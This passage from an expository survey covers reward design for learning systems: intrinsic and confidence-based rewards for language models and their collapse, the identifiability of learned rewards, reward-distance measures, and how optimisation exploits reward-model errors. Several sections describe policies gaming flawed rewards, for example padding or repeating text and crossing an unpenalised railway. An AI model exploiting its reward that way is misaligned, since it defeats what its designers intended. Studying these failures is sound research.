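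Empowerment does not fade with experience, so it could serve as a reward on its own, but only for someone who wants a system to keep its options open. Skill discovery produces a collection of behaviours, and another reward is needed to choose among them.

Even as aids, these rewards can fail to encourage exploration. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the system can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Otherwise, the display stays on and responds to buttons with random digits and colours, according to a rule the system already knows. Inspecting gives strictly more information, since the system could simulate the display. Yet the optimal policies for a count bonus (over 64 steps or more), for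 surprise and for empowerment all skip the inspection. Viteri and colleagues analyse optimal policies, so a system in training might still find the answer by chance. They also prove that the total information gained, without discounting, does reward every real improvement in exploration when the number of possible worlds is finite. But computing it requires a list of those worlds and a probability for each, which nobody has for a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

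## A language model's own confidence as a reward

Curiosity rewards lead a system towards what it cannot yet predict. With language models, researchers more often use intrinsic rewards that do the opposite, giving an answer a higher reward if the model was confident in it. This saves labour because it requires only a set of problems, whereas training on correct final answers also requires a known answer to each one. A confidence reward works to the extent that the model is more often right when it is confident.

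### Measuring confidence

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort these rewards into those based on token probabilities and those based on agreement between sampled answers. In the formulas below, π_t is the model's probability distribution for the token at position t, n is the number of tokens in the answer, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. KL(U ‖ π_t), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π_t is from U, and H is entropy.

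| Reward | Formula | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) | Token |
| Negative entropy | −(1/n) Σ H(π_t) | Token |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) Σ log π_t(token t) | Token |
| Sequence probability | product of all π_t(token t) | Token |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among N samples, otherwise 0 | Answer |

With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 90/10 split gives a self-certainty of 0.51 and a negative entropy of −0.33. An even split gives 0 and −0.69. Both measures depend on the whole distribution, whereas the next two depend only on the tokens the model wrote.

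Four of the formulas use token probabilities, but each produces a single number for the whole answer. GRPO, the algorithm He and colleagues used, then gives every token the same credit, so none of these rewards shows which step of the reasoning was good.

Length affects the token-based rewards differently. Sequence probability favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.73 and a six-token answer 0.53. The average log-probability is −0.105 for both, but this reward favours padding. Adding nine tokens of repetition to the three-token answer, each with a probability of 0.99, raises its average to −0.034.

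Majority voting avoids both problems but requires final answers that a program can compare. This suits mathematics much better than essays.

### Why confidence rewards sharpen

Sharpening means concentrating probability on the outputs that were already most likely. For majority voting, it follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each update fully maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ current policy),

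where β sets the penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of that update. The solution is

π_new(y) = π(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where y is a complete text, r(y) its reward, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Texts that end in the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probability is e^(1/β) times what it was, before division by Z. For all other texts the factor is 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds become

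p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

If a majority answer starts with a probability of 40% and β = 1, three updates raise its odds from 0.67 to 1.81, 4.93 and then 13.4, which correspond to probabilities of 64%, 83% and 93%. The calculation is the same whether or not the answer is right. If the majority answer is wrong and the right answer started at 35%, the right answer falls to 4% after the three updates.

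The rise continues because each update penalizes departure from the policy left by the previous update. If the penalty were always measured from the original policy, the 40% would stop at 64%. He et al. used no penalty in their main experiments. Adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, unsurprisingly, since a penalty that weak lets the odds grow by a factor of e^200.

He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes some progress. They checked this on four problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answers' shares of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to over 98% after 50 steps.

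Average log-probability has a similar effect. Maximising it raises each text's probability to the power 1 + 1/(βn) and then rescales the results. With an exponent of 2, two equally long texts at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. This argument does not cover self-certainty, because a text can score highly on it and still contain unlikely tokens. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so the claim that every confidence reward sharpens the model's distribution is less well established than the result for voting.

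More samples cannot correct a model that favours the wrong answer. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 45% of the time. A vote among 3 samples selects the right answer 43% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples only about 16% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from the random variation between votes. It concludes that nobody can generally detect the error without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. The paper's method addresses only the random variation, by making updates more cautious when the votes are split.

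GRPO, by contrast, reinforces each majority answer more strongly when the majority is smaller. If two of eight answers agree and the rest are scattered, each of the two gets a credit of about +1.7, but if seven agree, each gets only +0.38. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving a positive reward only when the votes are concentrated on one answer with a clear lead.

### Early parity and later collapse

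In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each training step used 64 problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. They trained one version on majority votes and another on the true answers, then tested both on three sets of competition problems.

At first, training on majority votes matched or slightly outperformed training on true answers. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the penalty and the update batch size, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. With the most stable settings combined, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems. It collapsed sooner with more samples per problem. With 32, it collapsed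 within 180 steps, while with eight or fewer it stayed stable for the whole first pass.

*Reward accuracy*, the share of answers that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the true label, can hide the problem early on. Suppose three of eight answers share a wrong majority answer, two are right and three contain other mistakes. The vote correctly gives 0 to the three with other mistakes, so reward accuracy is 3/8 even though the chosen label is wrong. Once all eight agree on the wrong answer, reward accuracy is 0. *TRUER* (2026) describes these "lucky hits" and adds that a separate verifier trained on majority answers can inherit their errors.

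The five rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
- Sequence probability led to very short answers.
- Negative entropy and average log-probability led to repetitive text.

The length calculations predict the last two of these failures. He et al. call collapse inevitable, which goes further than their results show. In their appendix, self-certainty stayed stable at every number of samples they tried, though it brought little improvement.

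In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from a standard mathematics test, for 100 passes each, using average log-probability as the reward. They then checked the model's answer when it always picks the most probable token. In 22 runs, training only made the model more confident in an answer that stayed right or stayed wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the two that improved, the most probable complete answer among the samples was usually right, even though picking the most probable token at each step had led to a wrong one.

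### Small sets of problems

He and colleagues also trained on subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. With 32 or 128 problems, training stayed stable. With 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three repetitions with different random seeds. The model trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512.

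This suggests using confidence rewards at test time, when a model has to solve a particular set of problems and can first train on them without labels. Training on 40 competition problems with majority voting as the reward did not collapse, and it improved accuracy both on those problems and on a different competition. A more extreme experiment used 32 problems chosen so that nearly every majority answer was wrong. Training made the model settle on those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other tests rose.

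That improvement cannot have come from learning correct answers to the 32 problems. One explanation, which He and colleagues take from earlier work, is that the model first learns to present answers in the expected format. Sharpening could also help on other problems where the majority answer was already right.

Majority-vote training provides further evidence that training on one problem affects others. Sharpening alone could raise a model's accuracy at most to that of its original majority votes. But after majority-vote training on a small test set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 48.9% of problems correctly with single samples, compared with 37.3% for the original model's majority vote over 1,024 samples. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68.1% and 50.8%. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

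The same kind of influence may explain why large sets are dangerous. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models N problems, each with two possible answers, whose preferences depend partly on a shared parameter, such as a general bias towards one answer. Each problem's own parameters get only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter collects the signal from every problem. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, which leaves the shared bias more time to grow. If it grows enough, all the problems end up with the same answer. The critical number of problems is roughly

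N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F_max/F]).

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. F is the average push that voting gives a problem at the start, and F_max is the largest push it can give. With votes among three samples, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the preferred answer, and F_max = 0.096. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, N_c is about 900 when p = 62% and about 8,000 when p = 73%. When p is above about 79%, the model predicts that a small shared bias dies out no matter how many problems there are.

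Ding's simulations agreed with these predictions. In a small Transformer (the type of network used in language models), removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But estimates made before training predicted which runs would collapse no better than assuming that every run would. Ding did not test a full-sized language model.

Small sets therefore seem reasonably safe for several hundred steps. This success is rather limited, though, because the main appeal of a reward without labels was that it could use any number of unlabelled problems.

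### Other models and subjects

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting and self-certainty on Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They used 1,024 training problems, more than He and colleagues found safe. Majority voting improved performance in mathematics and science only for models with extra mathematical pretraining. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single answer.

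Self-certainty collapsed in every setting, although it was one of the two slowest rewards to decline in He and colleagues' comparison. They tuned the settings for each reward separately, so its apparent stability may depend on careful tuning.

The same study found that wrong labels do not always ruin training. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when the researchers replaced 70% of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Those wrong labels stayed fixed and the other 30% were right, whereas in majority voting every label comes from the model and can change as it trains.

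How soon training collapses also depends on the starting model. He et al. found that a Llama base model collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, while a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. They suggest using the time to collapse as a test of how much a model will gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also tended to gain more from training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training.

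Rahman and colleagues made majority voting work for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by first fine-tuning it on 43,500 worked solutions. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help. Further pretraining on mathematical text increased the gain from the worked solutions but could not replace them. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers, so the method still uses labels, but at an earlier stage.

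### Two confidence rewards at once

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combines an answer-level reward with self-certainty. The method samples seven answers and rewards each by the share of samples that agree with it, so a minority answer still gets some reward. It rescales the two rewards separately within each group of seven so that self-certainty doesn't dominate, then weights them equally.

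It also adds a penalty called KL-Cov. For each token, the method multiplies how far the token's log-probability is above the average by how far its credit is above the average. It then penalizes changes in the probability of the 2% of tokens with the largest products. Many of these are already likely tokens in well-rewarded answers, and reinforcing those reduces variety fastest.

The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model still had at the end of training, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH500).

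| Model | Steps | True answers | Self-certainty alone | Combined rewards with KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 98% / 95% | 0% / 0% | 89% / 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 98% / 99% | 0% / 1% | 95% / 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 99% / 97% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 99% / 98% | 81% / 82% | 98% / 96% |

When the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained with the agreement reward alone, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to 0 between steps 120 and 140. Training with self-certainty alone shortened the answers from about 990 tokens to about 100. Training with both rewards stayed stable longer, but without KL-Cov, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. With KL-Cov, training stayed stable at three penalty strengths, the largest 200 times the smallest.

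These results show that the combination delays collapse, but not that it prevents it, and Joarder and colleagues claim only that it resists collapse. Their longest runs had 340 steps of 126 problems, or about 43,000 problem attempts. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000 steps of 64 problems, or 64,000 attempts. Steps with different batch sizes and learning rates are not strictly comparable, but Joarder and colleagues did not train long enough to rule out a similar collapse. Each result also comes from a single run.

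### Confidence compared with curiosity

A curiosity reward such as a novelty bonus shrinks as the system collects it, which eventually sends the system elsewhere, whereas a confidence reward such as majority vote grows during training because reinforcing an answer makes later samples agree more often. For the walker who chose Route B on nine mornings out of ten, a count bonus would favour Route A. A majority-vote reward with β = 1 would instead raise the share of Route B from 90% to 96% after one full update and to 99% after two.

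The two rewards also typically fail in opposite ways. A system rewarded for prediction error can keep watching a noisy television because it can never predict the noise, while a language model rewarded for average log-probability can produce repetitive text because it predicts the repetition almost perfectly.

A curious system also gets new evidence from its environment, even without a goal, whereas voting on a fixed set of problems provides no outside evidence. A correct answer that never appears among the samples gets no reward, and it usually becomes less likely as the majority answer gains probability. Confidence rewards are therefore poorly suited to searches such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the first success is hard to reach.

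A system can also combine the two kinds of reward. In R-Zero, which He and colleagues describe, one model writes problems and another solves them. The solver trains on majority votes, while the writer gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver's confidence is near 50%.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. A majority vote matches what people want only if the majority is usually right, and checking that requires at least a small sample of problems with known answers.

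## Fidelity in principle: what the data can and cannot reveal

The case for learning rewards from demonstrations or comparisons depends on an algorithm being able to recover the right reward function from them. This is a question of *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single reward function. More data reduces sampling error, but it cannot distinguish between two reward functions that would produce exactly the same data.

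### Changes that leave the data the same

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how far a reward function can change without changing the data. The table lists its main results. "Noisy" means that the chance of choosing an option rises with its value according to the Bradley–Terry and maximum-entropy formulas.

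| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy behaviour in every state | Potential-based shaping; redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | Potential-based shaping, if all starting states have the same potential; any change to steps that cannot occur |
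| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only changes to steps that cannot occur |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Scaling; in some tasks, other changes that keep the rewards in the same order |

*Redistribution* applies when a reward depends on which state comes next. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 for reaching them average 2, as do rewards of 0 and 4, or 2 and 2. Behaviour depends only on the average, so it cannot show which pair is right.

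Comparisons can therefore reveal more than demonstrations, and noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of people who pick the better clip shows how much better it is, but if people never make mistakes, their choices show only which clip is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the size of the gap matters. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. Error-free judges rank the prize above safety and safety above the loss whether the prize is 11 or 9. But the risky action is worth 0.5 on average with the larger prize and −0.5 with the smaller one, so it is the best choice only when the prize is 11.

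This advantage of noisy comparisons depends on people's errors following the assumed formula exactly. It also depends on comparing clips of different lengths, whereas most methods compare clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues point out that when clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. As with AIRL, the constant matters when attempts can differ in length, because adding −1 per step can make the best policy reach a goal as quickly as possible, while adding +1 can make it avoid the goal indefinitely. Comparing routes of different lengths, as in the walk to work, can determine the constant. The constant is irrelevant if every attempt lasts equally long, or if a language model receives a single score per answer, because it would then raise every score by the same amount.

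### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Someone who only wants an optimal policy for the environment the data came from can ignore shaping, scaling and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are good enough for this purpose. Error-free comparisons are the main exception, because of cases like the risky prize.

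Trained policies are rarely optimal, however. If a driver always takes the best of three routes, the recordings do not show which of the other two is worse. This does not matter for a policy that learns the best route, but a policy that falls slightly short could end up on either of the others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that optimal behaviour does not determine the ranking of policies in all but the most trivial environments. Noisy behaviour does determine the ranking if the noise follows the assumed formula.

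A change of environment can also turn harmless ambiguity into a serious error. In the redistribution example, the three pairs of rewards all average 2 when the two results are equally likely, but they average 3.6, 0.4 and 2 if the first result becomes 90% likely.

Combining two kinds of data helps if each resolves some ambiguity about the reward that the other doesn't. According to Skalse and colleagues, most kinds leave much the same ambiguity within one environment, so observing people in several environments may help more than adding another kind of feedback.

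### Goals and mistakes

These theorems assume that the algorithm knows how people turn their goals into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy perfectly still has to split it into R and p. Their argument has five steps:

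1. People make systematic mistakes, so the planner is unknown as well as the reward.
2. Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. For instance, one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
3. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, but some of the simplest explanations are absurd. The person may want nothing and act by fixed habit. Or the person may want exactly what they do at every moment, and never make a mistake. A short program can build either explanation from the policy.
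4. Any explanation (p, R) has a mirror image in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. The mirror image is about equally simple, since it only adds two minus signs.
5. A sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to contain facts about human bias that the behaviour does not determine. One of their examples is that irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

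Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of the second step trivial, but the result matters for *regret*, the return a policy loses compared with the best policy. A theorem they cite from Everitt and colleagues implies that for any policy an assistant adopts, some reward function that the observations cannot rule out would give that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

The third and fourth steps rely on a "reasonable" programming language, since an artificial language could make any explanation short. The fifth is a conjecture, supported by observations such as the fact that cultures disagree about what counts as rational. But even if the fifth step is wrong, simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. Watching the person in more environments may not help either, because the mirror image predicts the same behaviour everywhere.

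The argument shows that some assumption about people is necessary, but not how strong it has to be. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions will do, and that enough data can settle the rest. They note that people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this kind. A fairly weak one, that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, rules out both the mirror image and the person who wants nothing. It does not rule out the person who never makes a mistake. For that, an observer needs some independent idea of which actions are errors, and this is where the assumptions become difficult. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, met significant practical difficulties.

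### A slightly wrong model of the demonstrator

In practice, algorithms assume a simple planner, usually one that is optimal apart from random errors. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong that assumption can be before it spoils the inferred reward, and the answer depends on what the reward will be used for.

If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the standard noisy models of the demonstrator can be wrong only about the overall amount of noise. Assuming twice the true noise, for example, doubles the inferred rewards without changing the ranking. If the reward only has to have the right optimal policy, one common noisy model works for any demonstrator who, in every state, takes the best action more often than any worse one. It can therefore handle occasional mistakes of any pattern, but not a bias that makes the wrong action the usual one. A model that assumes perfect behaviour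 tolerates no error.

Assuming the wrong discount factor breaks the inference under either standard. Suppose someone chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 5 in 20 steps. With γ = 0.9 this is rational, since the later reward is worth only 5 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.61 now. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 would infer that the later reward is at most 1.22, because a larger one would have been worth waiting for. A wrong model of how the environment responds to actions causes the same kind of error. People may not even have a fixed discount factor, since behavioural research suggests that they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

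Skalse and Abate also report a more alarming result, that none of the three standard models is robust to small perturbations of the demonstrator's behaviour. This can happen when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent between two options. If they choose the left path 50.1% of the time, the fitted reward slightly favours left, and at 49.9% it slightly favours right. Training ignores the scale of a reward, so this tiny change in behaviour produces the opposite policy. The person would lose very little from the error in this case, which suggests that the theorem's worst case is harsher than typical use. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of people can cause large errors in the inferred reward but also, more encouragingly, that better models reduce those errors.

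### What people judge when they compare clips

Learning a reward from comparisons also requires a model of human choice. In the usual model, people compare clips by the sum of the rewards in each, called the *partial return*. Knox and colleagues give two examples where this seems wrong. In the first, every step gives a reward of −1 until the traveller reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts an even split, though most people would surely prefer the first. In the second example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, while the other shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return, even though its car is about to crash.

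Their alternative assumes that people judge how good the decisions were. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the return that the best policy would earn from a state. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of 0. The chance of picking clip 1 is then

P(person picks clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)).

Walking two steps away from the goal uses two steps and adds two more to the journey, so the regret is 4. The model therefore predicts that 98% of people prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

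To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each cell of road cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained. The average loss on choices not used for fitting was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which corresponds to assigning probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% to the choices people made. Regret fits better than partial return, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

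The researchers also trained policies on rewards fitted to these choices. With about 180 choices or more, both models led to nearly optimal policies. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often. The comparison favoured partial return in one respect, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return did worse than random behaviour. But the researchers used a single small game and told people its true rewards, so the result may not carry over to tasks where people have their own goals.

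The regret model is also harder to use, because computing V requires solving the task again each time the reward changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which considers how to get people to judge the way an algorithm assumes, acknowledges that partial return still appeals because it is simple. It adds that the main method for training language models on comparisons can be derived from either the regret model or the partial return model.

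*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge clips by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its optimal advantages, so the algorithm fits those advantages and treats them as rewards. The ideal potential function produced this same reward in the corridor, and it has the right optimal policy. The mistake can therefore be harmless and even speed up learning. However, comparisons between clips of equal length still don't determine the constant added to every step's reward. If the fit adds 0.1 to each step, an agent can collect more reward by taking longer to finish.

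### Means treated as ends

A similar confusion can have much worse results. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

They suppose that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value V of the state where it ends. If the algorithm assumes that only the rewards count, some of that value ends up in the learned reward. For the simplest case, in which people compare single steps from the same starting state and the learned reward depends only on the state, they prove that the learned reward equals V plus a constant. States that are only useful as a means then look good in themselves. Longer clips give a mixture,

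learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + βV,

up to scaling and a constant, where β is the degree of confusion.

Even a small β can produce a learned reward whose best policy never reaches the goal. In their example, a costly intermediate state leads to a goal worth 100, and its value is about 97 higher than that of the ordinary state where the system waits between trips. If β is 3%, the learned reward for the intermediate state is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94 per step. The full round trip averages only about 1 per step, so the best policy under the learned reward again stays in the intermediate state for ever.

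The two models of choice are nearly the same, and they predict identical choices when both clips start in the same state, because V(start) cancels. The result differs from the harmless case because of how the algorithm stores what it learns. An advantage subtracts the value of the state the system is leaving, so standing still in a useful state brings no extra reward. A reward that depends only on the state has no such subtraction, so the system receives V at every step it stays.

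The shaping that Christiano and colleagues found helpful in their learned rewards therefore also has a drawback, and Marklund and colleagues cite the same work as evidence of confusion between reward and value. They expect severe problems when the best states are hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in a state that is useful but undesirable in itself. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit the mixture formula exactly.

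### Many kinds of feedback as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single formula for demonstrations, comparisons and many other kinds of feedback. Each is a choice c from a set of options, and each option stands for some behaviour of the robot, written ψ(c). The probability of the choice is

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum of the same expression over all options,

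where r is the total reward of the behaviour and β now measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two attempts shown | The attempt itself |
| Demonstration | Every attempt the person could have made | The attempt itself |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly to include the push |
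| Switching the robot off | Off, or do nothing | Stopping now, or carrying on as planned |
| An instruction in words | Everything the person could have said | Any attempt that fits the words |
| A handwritten reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the robot would do if trained on it |

Suppose a robot's current plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2, stopping is worth 0, and β is 1. The chance that someone switches the robot off is 88% if the plan is worth −2 and 12% if it is worth 2, so if someone does, the probability that the plan was bad rises from 50% to 88%. A later comparison or correction can update the same estimate, which is the main practical benefit of a common formula. In the last row, a handwritten reward is also only evidence about what the designer wanted.

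The formula still assumes that people are rational apart from random errors, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. It also adds an assumption about which options people had. In a comparison the options are shown on the screen, but in a demonstration the algorithm has to infer them. If a walker avoids a garden because the gate is locked, an algorithm that treats the gate as open will infer that the walker dislikes gardens. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found wrong option sets to be catastrophic in some cases.

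### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers can test a learned reward by training a policy on it, but this takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. Several measures instead compare two reward functions directly. A useful measure has to first remove differences due to shaping and scaling, because these change the reward values without changing which policies are better.

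Skalse and Abate describe a family of such measures, called STARC. One version works in three steps:

1. Choose any policy and replace the reward of each step by that step's expected advantage under the policy. This removes potential-based shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the resulting list of numbers by its length (the square root of the sum of squares), which removes scaling.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two lists. The result runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for opposites.

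In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the chosen policy is to always step right. Stepping right has an advantage of 0 everywhere, so we only need to calculate the advantages of stepping left. With the success reward, cell 3 has a value of 1 and cell 2 a value of 0.9, so stepping left from cell 3 has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The table gives the other advantages and the resulting distances.

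| Reward | Advantage of stepping left from cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Distance from the success reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | −0.07, −0.15, −0.17, −0.19 | 0 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | −0.07, −0.15, −0.17, −0.19 | 0 |
| Plus 0.1 per step right | −0.11, −0.12, −0.12, −0.12 | 0.13 |
| Plus 0.5 per step right | −0.24, 0.04, 0.10, 0.17 | 0.83 |

The smaller bonus keeps the goal route optimal but changes the ranking of some worse policies. With the larger bonus, stepping left has a positive advantage in three cells, so we can see the incentive to shuttle without any training. Skalse and Abate prove that worst-case regret is low if and only if the STARC distance is small.

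EPIC, an earlier measure from Gleave and colleagues (2020), removes shaping by averaging over randomly sampled states and actions. It then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. EPIC needs no model of the environment, but its samples can include impossible steps, such as a jump from cell 0 to cell 4. A learned reward may be meaningless on such steps because no training data covered them. DARD, a successor from Wulfe and colleagues (2022), uses a model of the environment to keep the comparison closer to steps that can occur.

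All three measures compare one reward function with another, so they can show how far a learned reward is from the true one only in benchmarks where the true reward is known. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which helped practitioners in the Lunar Lander experiment, needs only a person's ranking of some attempts. It is a rank correlation, so if the reward agrees with the person on eight of ten pairs of attempts and disagrees on two, the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

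The coefficient covers only the attempts that the person ranked. Suppose someone ranks three attempts in the corridor from best to worst: one that reaches the goal, one cut off at cell 2, and one that never leaves the start. Under the bonus of 0.5 these attempts earn 2.45, 0.95 and 0, so the coefficient is a perfect 1, although the distance from the success reward is 0.83. The ranking contains no attempt that shuttles back and forth, which is what a policy trained on the bonus would learn to do.

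## Fidelity under pressure: what happens when a learned reward is optimised

A reward model learns from people's judgements of one set of attempts, but training then moves the policy towards attempts that nobody has judged. Whether the policy ends up doing what people want depends on how accurate the reward model is on these new attempts, and a low error on the old ones does not guarantee that accuracy.

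### How a small error becomes a large one

In the walk-to-work example, the reward learned from comparisons was −1 per step and −4.20 per wet cell. Suppose one of 1,000 recorded walks took a third route, three steps long, across a railway line. A single crossing barely affects the fit, so the learned reward treats the line as ordinary ground and gives this walk −3, though people would give it −50. Averaged over all the recorded walks, the error is only 47/1,000 = 0.047. But the railway route has the highest learned return, ahead of Route B at −6, so a policy trained on this reward crosses the line every morning, and people would rate each trip 44 lower than Route B.

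More data does not always help. With 10,000 walks but still only one crossing, the average error falls to 0.0047, yet the policy takes the railway anyway.

A short calculation shows what would help. Let e(π) be the average size of the reward's error over the attempts that policy π makes. The policy π̂ that is best under the learned reward scores at least as high under it as the truly best policy π*, so

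true return of π* − true return of π̂ ≤ e(π*) + e(π̂).

In the example the right-hand side is 0 + 47, and the actual loss is 44. A reward that is accurate on the attempts of both policies is therefore safe to optimise. The error on the recorded data limits e(π̂) only through

e(π̂) ≤ C × e(data),

where C, the *coverage factor*, is the most that π̂ multiplies the frequency of any attempt compared with the data. The policy crosses the railway 1,000 times as often as the recorded walkers did, and 1,000 × 0.047 = 47.

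*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives a related bound for training with a penalty on distance from the starting model. If rewards are bounded, the error term is too, but the coverage term can be arbitrarily large. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares two ways of using a fitted reward. A greedy rule picks the option with the highest fitted reward, and its guarantee requires data on every option that could rank highest under some plausible reward. A pessimistic rule marks an option down when there is little data on it, and its guarantee requires data only on what the best policy does. On the walk to work, the pessimistic rule would mark down a route with one recorded crossing and choose Route B. However, it is harder to implement than the greedy rule.

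The direction of the error also matters. If the learned reward had given the railway −97 instead of −3, the error would have been just as large but harmless, because the policy would have avoided the railway. Training favours options whose reward is too high, so overestimates affect the policy more than underestimates, even when the two cancel out on average in the data.

### The first measured curves

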